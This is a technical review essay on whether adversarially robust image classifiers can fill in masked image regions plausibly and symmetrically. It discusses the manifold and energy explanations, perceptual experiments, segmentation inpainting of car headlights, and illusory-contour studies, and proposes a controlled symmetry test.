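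This makes the theorem close to a restatement of what it explains. It leaves open why robust training should produce off-manifold robustness in particular, since adversarial training penalises sensitivity in all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the classification loss counteracts this penalty only in some directions. To tell cats from dogs, a network must respond to changes along the sheet, where cats and dogs differ. No training photograph lies off the sheet, so becoming insensitive there does not increase the classification loss. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this for deep networks.

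Their experiments support this. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, estimated the sheet with an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them), and measured how much the output changed under noise along the sheet and noise off it. As they strengthened the robustness term, sensitivity off the sheet fell steadily, while sensitivity along it hardly changed at first. Past a certain strength, sensitivity along the sheet also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply.

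They also compared the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator whose gradient points towards more probable images. On both CIFAR-10 and a 64-pixel version of ImageNet, the similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined, so more robustness does not always make gradients more readable. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) looks for a similar middle ground in models trained jointly to classify and generate, using human judgements for comparison.

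*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) still relies on the manifold account when choosing adversarially trained ImageNet networks to guide image edits. But the theorem behind that account concerns tiny changes to images on the manifold, and completion meets neither condition. A photograph with a grey square over one eye is not a natural image, and the search changes it by far more than the perturbation limit used in training. The theorem therefore doesn't show that gradients stay readable over such distances, though Engstrom and colleagues' inversions suggest they do.

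### Reading a classifier as an energy model

Another family of explanations treats the robust classifier as an implicit model of which images are probable. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) points out that adversarial training resembles energy-based training. Energy-based training uses gradient steps to produce images that strongly activate the network, then adjusts the weights so that these images activate it less. Adversarial training does much the same with perturbed photographs. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) uses this resemblance to explain why robust classifiers can generate images.

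If $f_y(x)$ is the network's raw score for class $y$, the energy of an image–label pair is, as before, $E(x,y)=-f_y(x)$. The energy of the image alone is $E(x)=-\log\sum_{y'}e^{f_{y'}(x)}$, and the cross-entropy loss is the difference between the two:

$$-\log p(y\mid x) = E(x,y) - E(x)$$

This identity shows a weakness in the energy account, because the training objective does not determine $E(x)$. Adding the same quantity $c(x)$ to every class score lowers both energies by $c(x)$, so their difference and the loss do not change. The adversarial loss does not change either, because the attack also depends only on the difference. If a robust classifier does give natural images low energy, the cause must lie in the architecture and the way gradient descent finds solutions.

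In these terms, a completion that lowers its loss by making the image less probable overall raises $E(x)$. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) found that untargeted attacks, which increase the loss for the correct label, produced images with lower energy than the original photographs. Targeted attacks, which reduce the loss for a chosen label, produced images with higher energy. A completion also reduces the loss for a chosen label, so it may add a recognisable eye while making the image less probable under the classifier's energy function.

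Later work has made the energy view more useful without showing that plain robust classifiers are good image models. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* that robust classifiers trade image quality against variety when they generate images. Better starting points for each class and an adaptive stopping rule made the classifiers' scores competitive with those of models trained for both classification and generation. Generative training can also leave a model much less robust than adversarial training does. In Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, a joint energy-based model classified only 7.28% of images correctly under a PGD attack, against 55.08% for an adversarially trained model, even though the joint model's generated images were closer in energy to real ones. In their slides in *Scalable Energy-Based Models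 via Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) credit robust classifiers with classification, robustness and explanation, but leave the generation column blank.

The manifold account seems better than the energy account at explaining why a fill contains an eye instead of static. Its measurable prediction about gradients held up. The energy account is more helpful for understanding why the eye may be exaggerated or out of place.

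### Readable images without adversarial training

Adversarial training isn't the only way to produce readable gradients, which is a reason to doubt that the attacks themselves teach the network something about objects. Srinivas and colleagues credit Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) with coining the term "perceptually aligned gradients" and finding them in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's predictions over many noisy copies of an image. Srinivas and colleagues found the same rise and fall in readability when they replaced adversarial training with smoothing, or with a direct penalty on the size of the gradient. Strong robustness isn't required either. Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) reported readable gradients in networks that were trained against weak adversaries and had little resistance to attack.

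Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, go further and leave the network alone. They generate images from CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions and which small perturbations fool easily. Their method changes how the search represents the image. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, it adjusts a stack of images at resolutions from 1×1 up to 224×224, enlarges them all to full size and adds them up:

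$$I = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

Here $P_r$ is the component with $r \times r$ pixels, and the tanh function keeps the result in the valid range. Let $g$ be the gradient on the full-size image and $U_r$ the enlargement from resolution $r$. Ignoring the tanh, a gradient step on all the components changes the image in the direction $-\sum_r U_rU_r^{\top}g$, where $U_r^{\top}$ adds up the gradient over neighbouring pixels. These sums are close to zero where the gradient alternates from pixel to pixel, as in static, so only the finest components change there. If the gradient has the same sign over a large area, all the components change in the same direction. The search therefore favours broad shapes over static for any network.

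The method also shifts the image at random and adds noise at each step, averaging over 32 altered copies. Averaging over noise resembles randomised smoothing, so the search follows a smoothed version of the network's gradient even though the network was not smoothed in training. Fort and Whitaker found that the alterations and the stack of resolutions worked only in combination. Optimising the pixels directly produced noise. Adding the alterations and using three CLIP models at once produced some structure, but only the full method produced natural-looking pictures.

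They show one completion, a masked photograph filled in with the prompt "a city skyline at night". The filled region blends well with its surroundings, but one example is little evidence of how often the method works. They also report that quality varies between runs and that some CLIP models make poor generators for no obvious reason.

Engstrom and colleagues' objection applies fully here, because the search itself is biased towards image-like solutions. But that bias towards broad shapes can't alone produce a volcano from a caption, so the information about volcanoes has to come from the network. Standard training seems to leave plenty of readable information in a network, mixed with brittle cues that an unrestricted search finds first. Adversarial training removes many of those cues from the network, while Fort and Whitaker's search avoids them.

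Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, offer some independent support for this mixture. Following Ilyas and colleagues, they trained classifiers on mislabelled adversarial images, so that only non-robust features were useful. They then tested the classifiers on images rebuilt from a robust network's features. Accuracy should have been at chance if the non-robust features were unrelated to visible ones. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the classifiers scored 21% to 23%. In a stricter control, where the visible features pointed to wrong labels, they scored 11% to 14%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%, even the control classifiers scored 22% to 24%. The non-robust features seem to be partly fragments of visible parts, such as the texture of a dog's nose, though the effect in the CIFAR-10 control is small.

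A recognisable completion is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training does anything special. It could reflect information that most image networks contain, and its smoothness could come from the search that produced it.

### What people can recognise

Most of the work above judges readability by looking at pictures or by comparing one network's gradients with another's. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested it with human participants in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. The researchers started from white noise and adjusted it until the activations it produced at one stage of a network matched those of a photograph. The result is a model metamer, an image that the network treats as nearly identical to the photograph from that stage on. Around 20 participants per experiment then assigned each metamer to one of 16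 categories.

For ten standard networks, people's ability to recognise the metamers fell from stage to stage and ended near chance, although the networks still classified them correctly. Many metamers from late stages looked like noise. Adversarial training made metamers much easier to recognise in every variant tested, but those from late stages remained less recognisable than photographs. Adding a smoothness constraint to the search with a standard network also helped, but less than adversarial training did, which qualifies Fort and Whitaker's result.

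Training with random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones had no comparable benefit. This does not contradict the results on smoothing, because smoothing normally uses noise many times stronger. A random perturbation with an $L_2$ length of 3 moves each of 150,528 pixel values by less than 1% of its range.

Across 26 networks, more robust ones had more recognisable metamers (a rank correlation of 0.73), but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Robust accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which robust model will give the most readable completions.

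Feather and colleagues also found that other networks tended not to recognise the metamers that people could not recognise. Part of what a network ignores is specific to that network, and some details of a completion may be too. Recognition is also a lenient test of structure, because a participant who sees a dog's face with one eye too high will still choose "dog".

### What the network uses

An image that is easy to interpret can still mislead us about how the network makes its predictions. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested the common assumption that the pixels with the largest gradients matter most to the prediction.

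Their measure, DiffROAR, works by removing pixels and retraining. Rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradient in the network under test. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$ per cent of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent. Train a new network on each copy and subtract the accuracies:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

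A positive score means the large gradients mark the more informative pixels. Random rankings score zero on average. Retraining matters because a network that has never seen blacked-out images may fail on them for that reason alone.

On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, standard ResNets scored below zero whenever $k$ was under about 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less informative than those with the smallest. Robust ResNets scored above zero, and larger training budgets raised their scores further. Robust versions of other architectures also scored higher than standard ones. With 20% of pixels kept, standard DenseNet121, InceptionV3 and VGG11 scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, and the robust versions scored about 15.

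These results assume that the retrained networks use the same features as the original one, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge this as the method's main limitation. They therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which the informative part of each image is known. Each image stacks two square blocks. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines that carries no information about the class. The digit is on top in half of the images. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the uninformative block almost never changed a prediction.

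Even so, the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When the team always put the digit on top, the standard networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. The team concluded that a standard network's gradient "leaks" features from other images. It highlights the bottom block even when the digit is on top, because other images have digits at the bottom.

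The leaked gradient correctly shows that drawing a digit in the empty block would change the score. The mistake is to treat the gradient as a description of what the network is using now, when it describes what would happen if the pixels changed. Filling a gap depends on the effect of such a change, so a standard model could have a strong gradient towards "headlight" in a grey patch simply because headlights occur at that position in other photographs.

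Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified dataset in which each image has many blocks but only one carries the signal. For this dataset, an idealised, infinitely wide standard network has a solution whose gradient is equally large on every block where the signal could occur. In their proof, the network's output depends on the image only through a sum over the blocks, as in the additive two-pixel classifier, whose fill is a class template.

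A numerical example suggests why adversarial training changes a network's gradients. Of five positions that can carry the signal, one is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the others are 0. An adversary can move each value by up to 0.35. A network that adds up the five values will fail, because the adversary can shift the sum by 1.75 and reverse its sign. The network can withstand the attack if it ignores values between −0.35 and 0.35 before adding, because the signal still has a magnitude of at least 0.65. It then has no gradient at the empty positions, which matches what the team saw in their robust networks.

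But the thresholded network still treats every position separately, even though its gradient is readable and marks exactly the evidence it uses. The robust results on BlockMNIST therefore don't show whether a network relates one part of an object to another. DiffROAR can't show this either. As Shah and colleagues note, it has nothing to measure when features are redundant, and a pair of matching headlights is redundant.

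### Why a good classifier may ignore matching parts

Training may also put little pressure on even the best possible classifier to learn how parts relate to each other. Srinivas and colleagues divide an image into signal, which helps to identify the class, and distractor, which does not. They prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier contains only signal. When the letter "A" was added to handwritten digits as a distractor, a robust network was relatively less sensitive to noise on the letter than a standard one.

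They define signal and distractor as regions of pixels, but the reasoning extends to relations between regions. Suppose that the probability of an image given its class splits into two factors, $p(x\mid y)=m(x)\,h_y(x)$. The factor $m(x)$ measures how well the left and right sides match and is the same for every class, while $h_y(x)$ covers everything else. If $\pi_y$ is the share of images in class $y$, Bayes' rule gives

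$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_y\,m(x)\,h_y(x)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{y'}\,m(x)\,h_{y'}(x)}=\frac{\pi_y\,h_y(x)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{y'}\,h_{y'}(x)}$$

If dogs, cats and primates all have matching eyes to the same degree, the matching factor $m(x)$ cancels out of the class probabilities, so a perfect classifier's gradient will not push a restored eye towards the visible one. An image generator does have to learn $m(x)$, because mismatched eyes make a picture improbable whatever the animal.

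Matching can still influence the gradient where classes differ in whether their parts match. Male fiddler crabs have one enormous claw and one small one, while a rock crab's claws are roughly equal. The full ImageNet has a separate class for each, so comparing the claws helps to tell them apart. Restricted ImageNet puts both under "crab", which removes most of that benefit. Real robust networks are far from perfect classifiers and may have learned to match parts anyway, as a by-product of something else.

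## What completion tests have found so far

Sandoval-Segura's test with a car appears to be the only published case in which someone hid one half of a matching pair from a robust model and checked whether the fill matched the other half. The other completion tests on robust models use optical illusions in which an outline is missing. These tests don't involve matching pairs, but they are relevant because completing an outline also requires information from outside the gap. In either kind of test, a plausible fill would be weak evidence that a model has learned symmetry or object structure, because Santurkar and colleagues found that even failed inpaintings tend to look plausible.

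### Four networks and one car

Sandoval-Segura used segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel instead of one class to the whole image, hoping that their gradients would be more readable than a classifier's and so produce better fills. All four networks sort pixels into the same 21 classes, including background, but their training differs. "Pre" is an off-the-shelf network with standard training. "RB" has a robust backbone, a ResNet-50 that was adversarially trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Sandoval-Segura then fine-tuned its output layers for segmentation. "AT-50" and "AT-101" have 50-layer and 101-layer backbones and were adversarially trained on segmentation itself, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03 and three PGD steps. Because computing power was limited, AT-50 went through its training photographs only nine times and AT-101 only three.

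The table gives two measures on 5,000 validation photographs, with and without the kind of attack used to train the AT networks. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels given the right class. Mean intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the predicted and true regions of a class overlap, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes.

| Network | Pixel accuracy (%) | Pixel accuracy under attack (%) | Mean IoU (%) | Mean IoU under attack (%) |
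|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre | 91.4 | 20.5 | 60.5 | 2.0 |
| RB | 82.1 | 68.4 | 19.0 | 7.9 |
| AT-50 | 88.2 | 80.4 | 32.2 | 15.5 |
| AT-101 | 82.0 | 74.5 | 6.8 | 4.5 |

Pixel accuracy overstates performance here because background covers so much of a typical photograph. A network that labelled every pixel "background" would score zero on the other 20 classes, so its mean IoU could not exceed 100/21, or about 4.8. AT-101 scored only 6.8 on clean photographs, so it could barely tell objects apart.

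The completion procedure is the one Santurkar and colleagues used, with a patch 100 pixels wide and a different loss. The search now tries to make the network reproduce the true segmentation map of the unmasked photograph. Averaged over the $N$ pixels, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x',y) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i(y_i\mid x')$$

where $p_i(y_i\mid x')$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of pixel $i$. The map includes the hidden pixels, so it tells the search where the object's outline runs behind the patch. In a photograph of an airliner, for example, AT-50 added a rudder and continued the cabin in a consistent shape, while AT-101 added what look like windows. The windows are more informative than the shape, because the map had already supplied the outline.

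The map helps much less with a headlight, because every pixel of a car is labelled "car", whether it belongs to the headlight, the bumper or the bonnet. A headlight therefore lowers the loss only if the network scores it as more car-like than bare paintwork.

Across seven photographs, the two AT networks usually produced plausible colours and shapes, while Pre produced fine, static-like patterns. RB did better than Pre, but not well enough to be useful, perhaps because the gradient used in the search also passes through output layers that had no adversarial training.

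To test symmetry, Sandoval-Segura masked the car's left and right headlights in turn. AT-50 produced a good right headlight but no plausible left one. AT-101's fills were more nearly symmetric but did not look like headlights. Sandoval-Segura concluded that neither network had produced symmetric headlights and that the quality of a fill depends on where the patch is.

AT-101's result is puzzling if "symmetry" means matching the visible headlight, because a fill that matched a real headlight would look like one. More likely, its two fills resembled each other. That could happen without the network comparing the two sides of the car at all. Suppose the photograph is perfectly symmetric apart from the patch. The version with the left headlight masked is then the mirror image of the version with the right one masked. If the network is also reflection-equivariant, each gradient step in one version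 mirrors the corresponding step in the other, and so do the finished fills:

$$x_I^{\text{right}} = \tau\, x_I^{\text{left}}$$

This holds even if the network paints the same class template in every photograph and ignores the visible headlight. A test that compares two fills with each other therefore measures equivariance. To measure whether a network predicts one half from the other, a test has to compare each fill with the real headlight on the opposite side.

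The same argument applies to AT-50. It filled in the right headlight well and the left one poorly, so either the photograph or the network was not quite symmetric. A slight turn of the car or a shadow on one side might explain the difference. AT-50 could still have used a template for the right headlight, since nobody changed the left one to see whether the fill on the right would change too.

### Faces, feet and whole scenes

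Sandoval-Segura also masked a biker's face and feet. Neither AT network could draw the face, but both matched the biker's skin colour when they filled in the legs. This is the clearest agreement between a fill and the visible part of the image in these examples. However, colour can spread into a patch from the skin just outside it, so the match is evidence of local continuation and doesn't show that the networks used one leg to predict the other.

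Another experiment reveals more about what the networks had learned. Sandoval-Segura started from a flat colour and let the search change every pixel, guided only by the true segmentation map. In the region labelled "car", AT-50 produced many partial cars with windows and wheels. It also produced human legs and part of an arm. AT-101's picture was more abstract, with several faces in the region for a person and many shapes that could be tail lights in the region for cars.

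So AT-101 had learned something about what faces look like, although it couldn't restore one in the right place. Both networks seem to have associated certain parts with a class and scattered those parts over the region with that label. This looks more like knowledge of classes than of object structure, though the evidence comes from one scene.

The failed headlight test is weak evidence against learned symmetry. It used one hand-picked car, with no numerical measure of symmetry and none of the controls needed to tell a real match from a chance one. Sandoval-Segura left out the fills from Pre and RB because their quality was too poor. AT-101 could hardly segment a photograph, and even AT-50 had about half of Pre's mean IoU. A network that can't reliably draw a headlight may fail to draw a matching one even if it has learned symmetry.

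Training the network on segmentation rather than classification may also have made the test harder. Its fills were less realistic than those of Santurkar and colleagues' classifier, which surprised Sandoval-Segura, though the short training may explain the difference. Labels for every pixel might be expected to teach a network more about local parts, but a single label for the whole image might push a classifier to learn more global features and give it less noisy gradients. If so, a fully trained robust classifier would be a fairer subject for the headlight test.

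### Running a robust classifier on illusions

A Kanizsa square consists of four black discs, each missing the quarter that faces the centre. People see a bright square lying on top of the discs, with edges that run across the blank paper between them. These blank gaps serve as the mask, and researchers test whether a network puts edges there.

Researchers first looked for such edges in *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours* (Baker and colleagues, 2018). The team took a network trained on natural images, retrained its last layer to tell "fat" shapes from "thin" ones, and then added random brightness noise to the pictures. If the network uses a pixel, noise at that pixel should correlate with its answers. The network did the task extremely accurately, but the team found no evidence that pixels along the illusory edges affected its decisions. *Neural Networks Trained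 on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) called that title's claim too strong, arguing that filled-in contours should appear in a network's internal representations. A network could represent a contour internally without its last layer using it.

Toosi and Miller (2024), in *Generative perceptual inference in deep neural network models of object recognition*, tried completion on a robust model. They used an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 with adversarial training on ImageNet. During training, a network sends errors backwards through its layers to work out how to change its parameters. Toosi and Miller run the same backward pass after training, with the parameters fixed, and use it to change the network's activity:

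1. Run the image through the network once.
2. Compute an error, either against target values in the last layer or against the activity that the original image produced.
3. Send the error back to the early layers and rescale it.
4. Add it to the activity there, and repeat.

One update is

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \alpha\, e_t$$

where $a_t$ is the early activity at step $t$, $e_t$ the rescaled error and $\alpha$ the step size. When the activity in question is the input image, this is close to the inpainting search. The search has no mask, however, so it can change the discs as well as the gaps, and it needs no true label. That is useful, because "square" isn't among the thousand classes.

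By 20 to 40 iterations, edge-like patterns had appeared in the area of the illusory square. In an October 2025 Bluesky thread, Toosi (2025) describes the "increase confidence" objective behind a result of this kind. It moves the activity away from the class to which the network initially assigns the lowest probability, which was "trolleybus" for the Kanizsa square.

It may seem strange that avoiding trolleybuses should produce a square. Let $f_j$ be the network's raw score for class $j$, $p_j$ the probability it assigns, and $k$ the class to avoid. If the search lowers $\log p_k$, it moves in the direction

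$$-\nabla \log p_k = \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j - \nabla f_k$$

The sum gives most weight to the classes that are already probable, so moving away from "trolleybus" also means moving towards those classes. This fits the change in the prediction, which began as "plectrum" and ended as "lampshade", with higher confidence.

The lampshade makes the result harder to interpret. The network may have joined up the edges of the discs, as people do, which would be contour closure. Or it may have drawn the side of a lampshade where one would fit, which would be knowledge of the lampshade class. Toosi's description, that the network found its closest meaningful interpretation, is compatible with both explanations.

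### Completion without a class

Toosi and Miller's later method, Prior-Guided Drift Diffusion, avoids this problem because its objective doesn't use classes. Toosi's *Generative Inference Demo* describes a search that moves away from a noisy representation of the input, adds a little random noise at each step and limits the total change. The user chooses which layer's representation to use. With an early layer, the search can use what the network has learned about edges and textures without relying on the class scores.

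A rough calculation suggests why this might work. Let $R(x)$ be the activity of the chosen layer, $x_0$ the original image and $n$ the initial noise. Suppose the search increases $\|R(x)-R(x_0+n)\|^2$ by plain gradient steps of size $\eta$. Near $x_0$, treat the layer as linear, with a matrix $J$ (the Jacobian) that gives the change in each activity for a small change in each pixel. Leaving out the extra noise and the limit on the total change, the image after $t$ steps has moved by

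$$x_t - x_0 = \big[I - (I + 2\eta J^\top J)^t\big]\, n$$

If $J$ sends a component of the noise to zero, the image does not change in that direction. The components to which the layer responds most strongly grow fastest. The search thus filters random noise into the patterns to which the layer is most sensitive around that image. If Srinivas and colleagues' manifold account is right, these patterns should look natural in a robust network and more like static in a standard one.

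Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, found such patterns directly in a diffusion model trained on natural images. They gave it a picture of scattered short line segments, some of which lined up to form a horizontal and a vertical contour. Its Jacobian showed that the model was most sensitive to changes that joined the separate segments into a continuous line. The model also assigned a higher probability to this picture than to one with random lines, and the highest to its own output, in which the contours were joined.

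Yun and colleagues then built a much simpler model to see how this could work. It describes an image as a sum of small edge-like features with strengths $z$. Its energy includes the term $\tfrac12 z^\top M z$, where the matrix $M$ has an entry for every pair of features. This is the same kind of interaction as the product $vh$ in the two-pixel example. The model was trained only to remove noise from natural images, and it learned to let edges that line up along a shared axis strengthen one another. Contour closure can therefore come from statistics about which edges occur together, without class labels or adversarial training. Matching two headlights is harder to explain this way, because the headlights are far apart and no line of edges connects them. However, many of the model's features had lost their direct connection to the image and seemed to keep distant parts consistent, so a model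 trained on denoising may be able to learn longer-range relations too.

### How the fill depends on the training images

Rubin's vase can be seen as a vase or as two faces in profile. Toosi and Miller ran their first algorithm on this picture with two robust ResNet-50s. The one trained on ImageNet produced vase-like patterns, and the one trained on faces produced face-like patterns. The input and the architecture were the same, so the difference must come from training. This is the clearest evidence of class knowledge among these illusion results.

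The training images also matter for the Kanizsa square. Toosi and Miller's 2025 workshop paper, *Unifying Gestalt Principles Through Inference-Time Prior Integration*, reports that networks trained on datasets of objects generate the illusion, while networks trained only on faces or scenes do not. According to Toosi's thread, three further architectures (VGG16, ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet-50) also produced the contours when trained on ImageNet, but not when trained on faces or places.

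This is evidence against the idea that convolutional layers close contours automatically. It is also a little surprising if closure needs only edge statistics, since photographs of places contain plenty of long, straight edges. One explanation is that networks learn more about closed outlines from photographs of single objects. Another is that the search needs different settings for different networks. The public demo loads separate settings for each illusion, covering two kinds of noise, the update rate, the number of iterations, the layer and the size of the allowed change. A contour that doesn't appear with one combination might appear with another.

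Toosi and Miller (2024), in *Illusions as Features*, make the more ambitious theoretical claim that the errors a robust classifier sends back approximate the gradient of $\log p(x\mid y)$, the log-probability of the image given its class. By Bayes' rule, an exact classifier's gradient also contains the term $-\nabla_x \log p(x)$, so the approximation is good only where that term is small or barely changes the gradient's direction. That term cancels the pull towards a matching eye when every class has matching eyes to the same degree. If the errors followed $\log p(x\mid y)$ alone, the pull would remain and a robust classifier would restore matching eyes. A later preprint, *Generative inference unifies feedback processing for learning and perception*, makes the more cautious claim that, under stated assumptions, the gradients approximate directions that are informative about the data distribution.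 This could hold for edges and textures but not for matching eyes.

### Examples, measurements and standard networks

Toosi and Miller's first paper relies on example images, which show the Kanizsa result at two iterations and the vase result for two networks. It doesn't measure how strong the new edges are, and it includes no comparison picture with the discs turned outwards and no standard network. The later thread compares architectures and training sets but doesn't compare robust training with standard training. It also extends the method to other illusions, including neon colour spreading, in which people see a tinted disc where there are only coloured lines. In the preprint's simulations, as in recordings from early visual cortex, layers that receive feedback respond late, and these responses disappear when the feedback is disrupted.

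A newer demo, *Human Hallucination Prediction*, claims that robust networks can predict what people will hallucinate, but gives no data to support this. Users can bias its search towards any ImageNet class, so they can try the experiment that the NeurIPS reviewer wanted from Santurkar and colleagues, which was to keep the picture fixed and change only the target label.

An earlier experiment shows how much a comparison picture can change the result. *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours* (2021), by Pang and colleagues, tested a network with feedback connections that had learned to recognise squares. The network saw discs with the cuts facing inwards, as in the illusion, and control figures with the cuts facing outwards or at random. Over 50 time steps, the average probability of "square" rose by more than 40% for the illusion and by around 20% for the controls.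 The illusion had a real effect, but about half of the rise would have happened without it. Toosi and Miller's pictures don't allow this comparison.

Toosi tested two recurrent networks trained on ImageNet and concluded that feedback connections alone are not enough, because neither network developed the delayed responses seen in the brain. Adversarial training may not be necessary. In *Visualizing Illusory Contours Perceived by Deep Neural Networks*, Kobayashi and Nishida (2026) used several convolutional networks trained to recognise objects, and their abstract mentions no adversarial training. They searched for an image whose internal representation matched that of an illusory figure, while constraining the pixels of the shapes that induce the illusion. Illusory shapes appeared when they matched representations in early layers, but not when they used untrained networks or control images.

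This is closer to masked completion than Toosi and Miller's method is, because the visible parts are constrained and only the gaps are free. It also resembles Feather and colleagues' metamer experiments. The original figure, with its gaps left blank, already matches its own representation perfectly. If the search ends with a visible square instead, the two pictures must have nearly the same representation at that layer. The square is therefore evidence of what the layer fails to distinguish, and some of its appearance may come from how the search was set up. Kobayashi and Nishida also got blurry but discernible surfaces from networks trained to predict activity in the early human visual cortex, so training on object labels may not be essential.

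None of the illusion results shows whether a network prefers mirror symmetry, even when the finished picture looks symmetric. A Kanizsa square and Rubin's vase are already symmetric before the search begins. A network that only joined nearby edges would still produce a symmetric square, because the discs on the left mirror those on the right. To test for a preference for symmetry, an experimenter would need a figure in which continuing the visible edges produces a different shape from mirroring the opposite side.

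## How to design a symmetry test and measure it against chance

A restored headlight may match the visible one because the network used the visible one. It may also match because most headlights look alike, or because evening light gives everything in the photograph the same orange tint. One hand-picked car isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. A better test needs many images, and comparisons for which the explanations predict different results.

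### The procedure

1. Choose photographs of objects seen from the front, in classes the network knows, and mark each object's axis of symmetry.
2. Mask one member of a mirrored pair, such as the left headlight, choosing the side at random for each image.
3. Fill in the patch with the search that Santurkar and colleagues used, keeping the settings the same for every image and the visible pixels fixed.
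4. Flip the visible counterpart about the axis so that it lies on top of the fill.
5. Score how similar the two are, using only the pixels inside the patch.

The images need parts that differ from one object to the next, because a class template would match identical parts. Researchers have already marked symmetry axes on many images. *Classical Versus Deep Mirror-Symmetry Scoring* (Woehrer, 2026) compares 13 ways of scoring mirror symmetry on 668 images with one main axis each. But 199 of these are artworks, and others may not contain any object the network has a class for, so marking axes on ImageNet photographs is probably better.

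Symmetric objects often don't look symmetric in photographs, for example because a head is turned away from the camera or lit from one side. *Learning Symmetry Consistent Deep CNNs for Face Completion* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) corrects for both in a network that repairs one half of a face by copying from the other. The network estimates which points on the two halves correspond, then multiplies each copied pixel by an estimated brightness ratio. If the skin has a value of 0.6 on the left and 0.4 on the right, the ratio is 1.5, and a right-eye pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.3 on the left. A symmetry test can correct the flipped counterpart in the same way, provided the ratio comes from the skin around the eyes, because a ratio taken from the filled-in region would hide some of the mismatch.

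The flip also has to be exact. In a picture 224 pixels wide with a central axis, the axis runs between two columns, and column 60 corresponds to column 165. Woehrer resamples every image so that the chosen axis also falls between two columns, and fills areas outside the original picture with a constant colour, because reflected pixels would add symmetry that the picture didn't have.

### Mask shape and size

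A mask that traces a round headlight reveals its shape, so the same plain shape should cover every headlight in the set, with enough margin to hide the rim.

Psychologists call the perception of an object's hidden part amodal completion. According to Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024), in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, people both extend visible edges smoothly behind the obstacle and complete shapes symmetrically. *Perceptual organization and visual awareness* calls the smooth extension local completion and the symmetric kind global completion. The two produce the same shape in some pictures and different shapes in others, which are called divergent.

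A symmetry test needs pictures where mirroring the visible side and continuing the area around the mask give different results. Suppose a butterfly has a white spot on each wing, and the mask covers one spot and some of the plain wing around it. Continuing the surroundings gives a plain wing, while mirroring the other side gives a spot. An eye surrounded by fur also works, because continuing the fur doesn't produce an eye. If a model restores the spot or the eye, that rules out only local continuation, since the model could still have used a class template.

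The mask should also be well under half the size of the object. *Electrophysiological evidence of the amodal representation of symmetry in extrastriate areas* notes that people usually favour the symmetric completion but may switch to the local one when half the shape is hidden. Networks may behave differently, but a large mask also shows them less of the object.

The edges of square masks line up with the network's filters, which may be another drawback. Mortazavi and Yan (2020), in *The Impact of Hole Geometry on Relative Robustness of In-Painting Networks*, trained an inpainting network separately on upright rectangles, rotated rectangles, other geometric shapes and irregular masks from video. Training on upright rectangles gave the worst results on other kinds of hole, and rotating the rectangles largely fixed this. Robust classifiers don't train on holes, so they may not have this weakness.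 Repeating part of the test with rotated and irregular masks would show whether the square shape matters.

### Choosing a similarity measure

Woehrer tested whether each method gave an image's true axis a higher score than copies of that axis shifted by 3 to 10% of the crop size or tilted by 3 to 10 degrees. A skill of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so 0.80 means the true axis scored higher in 90% of the comparisons. The table shows four of the methods. The last column is for images with a grey square covering 30% of the shorter side.

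| What the method compares | Clean images | Heavy noise | Grey square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Edge directions (HOG) | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Second layer of AlexNet | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Early stage of a newer network | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

These scores compare whole pictures with their mirror images, so the ranking may not carry over exactly to small patches.

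**Pixels.** Pixel measures count a shadow as a mismatch, and squared error also favours blur. Suppose that the value $c$ of a given pixel in the counterpart varies from car to car with variance $\sigma^2$. The class-average patch then has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$. For a sharp fill $f$ with the same mean and variance, whose correlation with the counterpart is $r$, the error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-c)^2\big] = 2\sigma^2(1-r)$$

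The sharp fill scores better than the blurry average only if $r$ is above 0.5. A fill that depends on the visible headlight, but with a correlation of only 0.3, would therefore score worse than that average.

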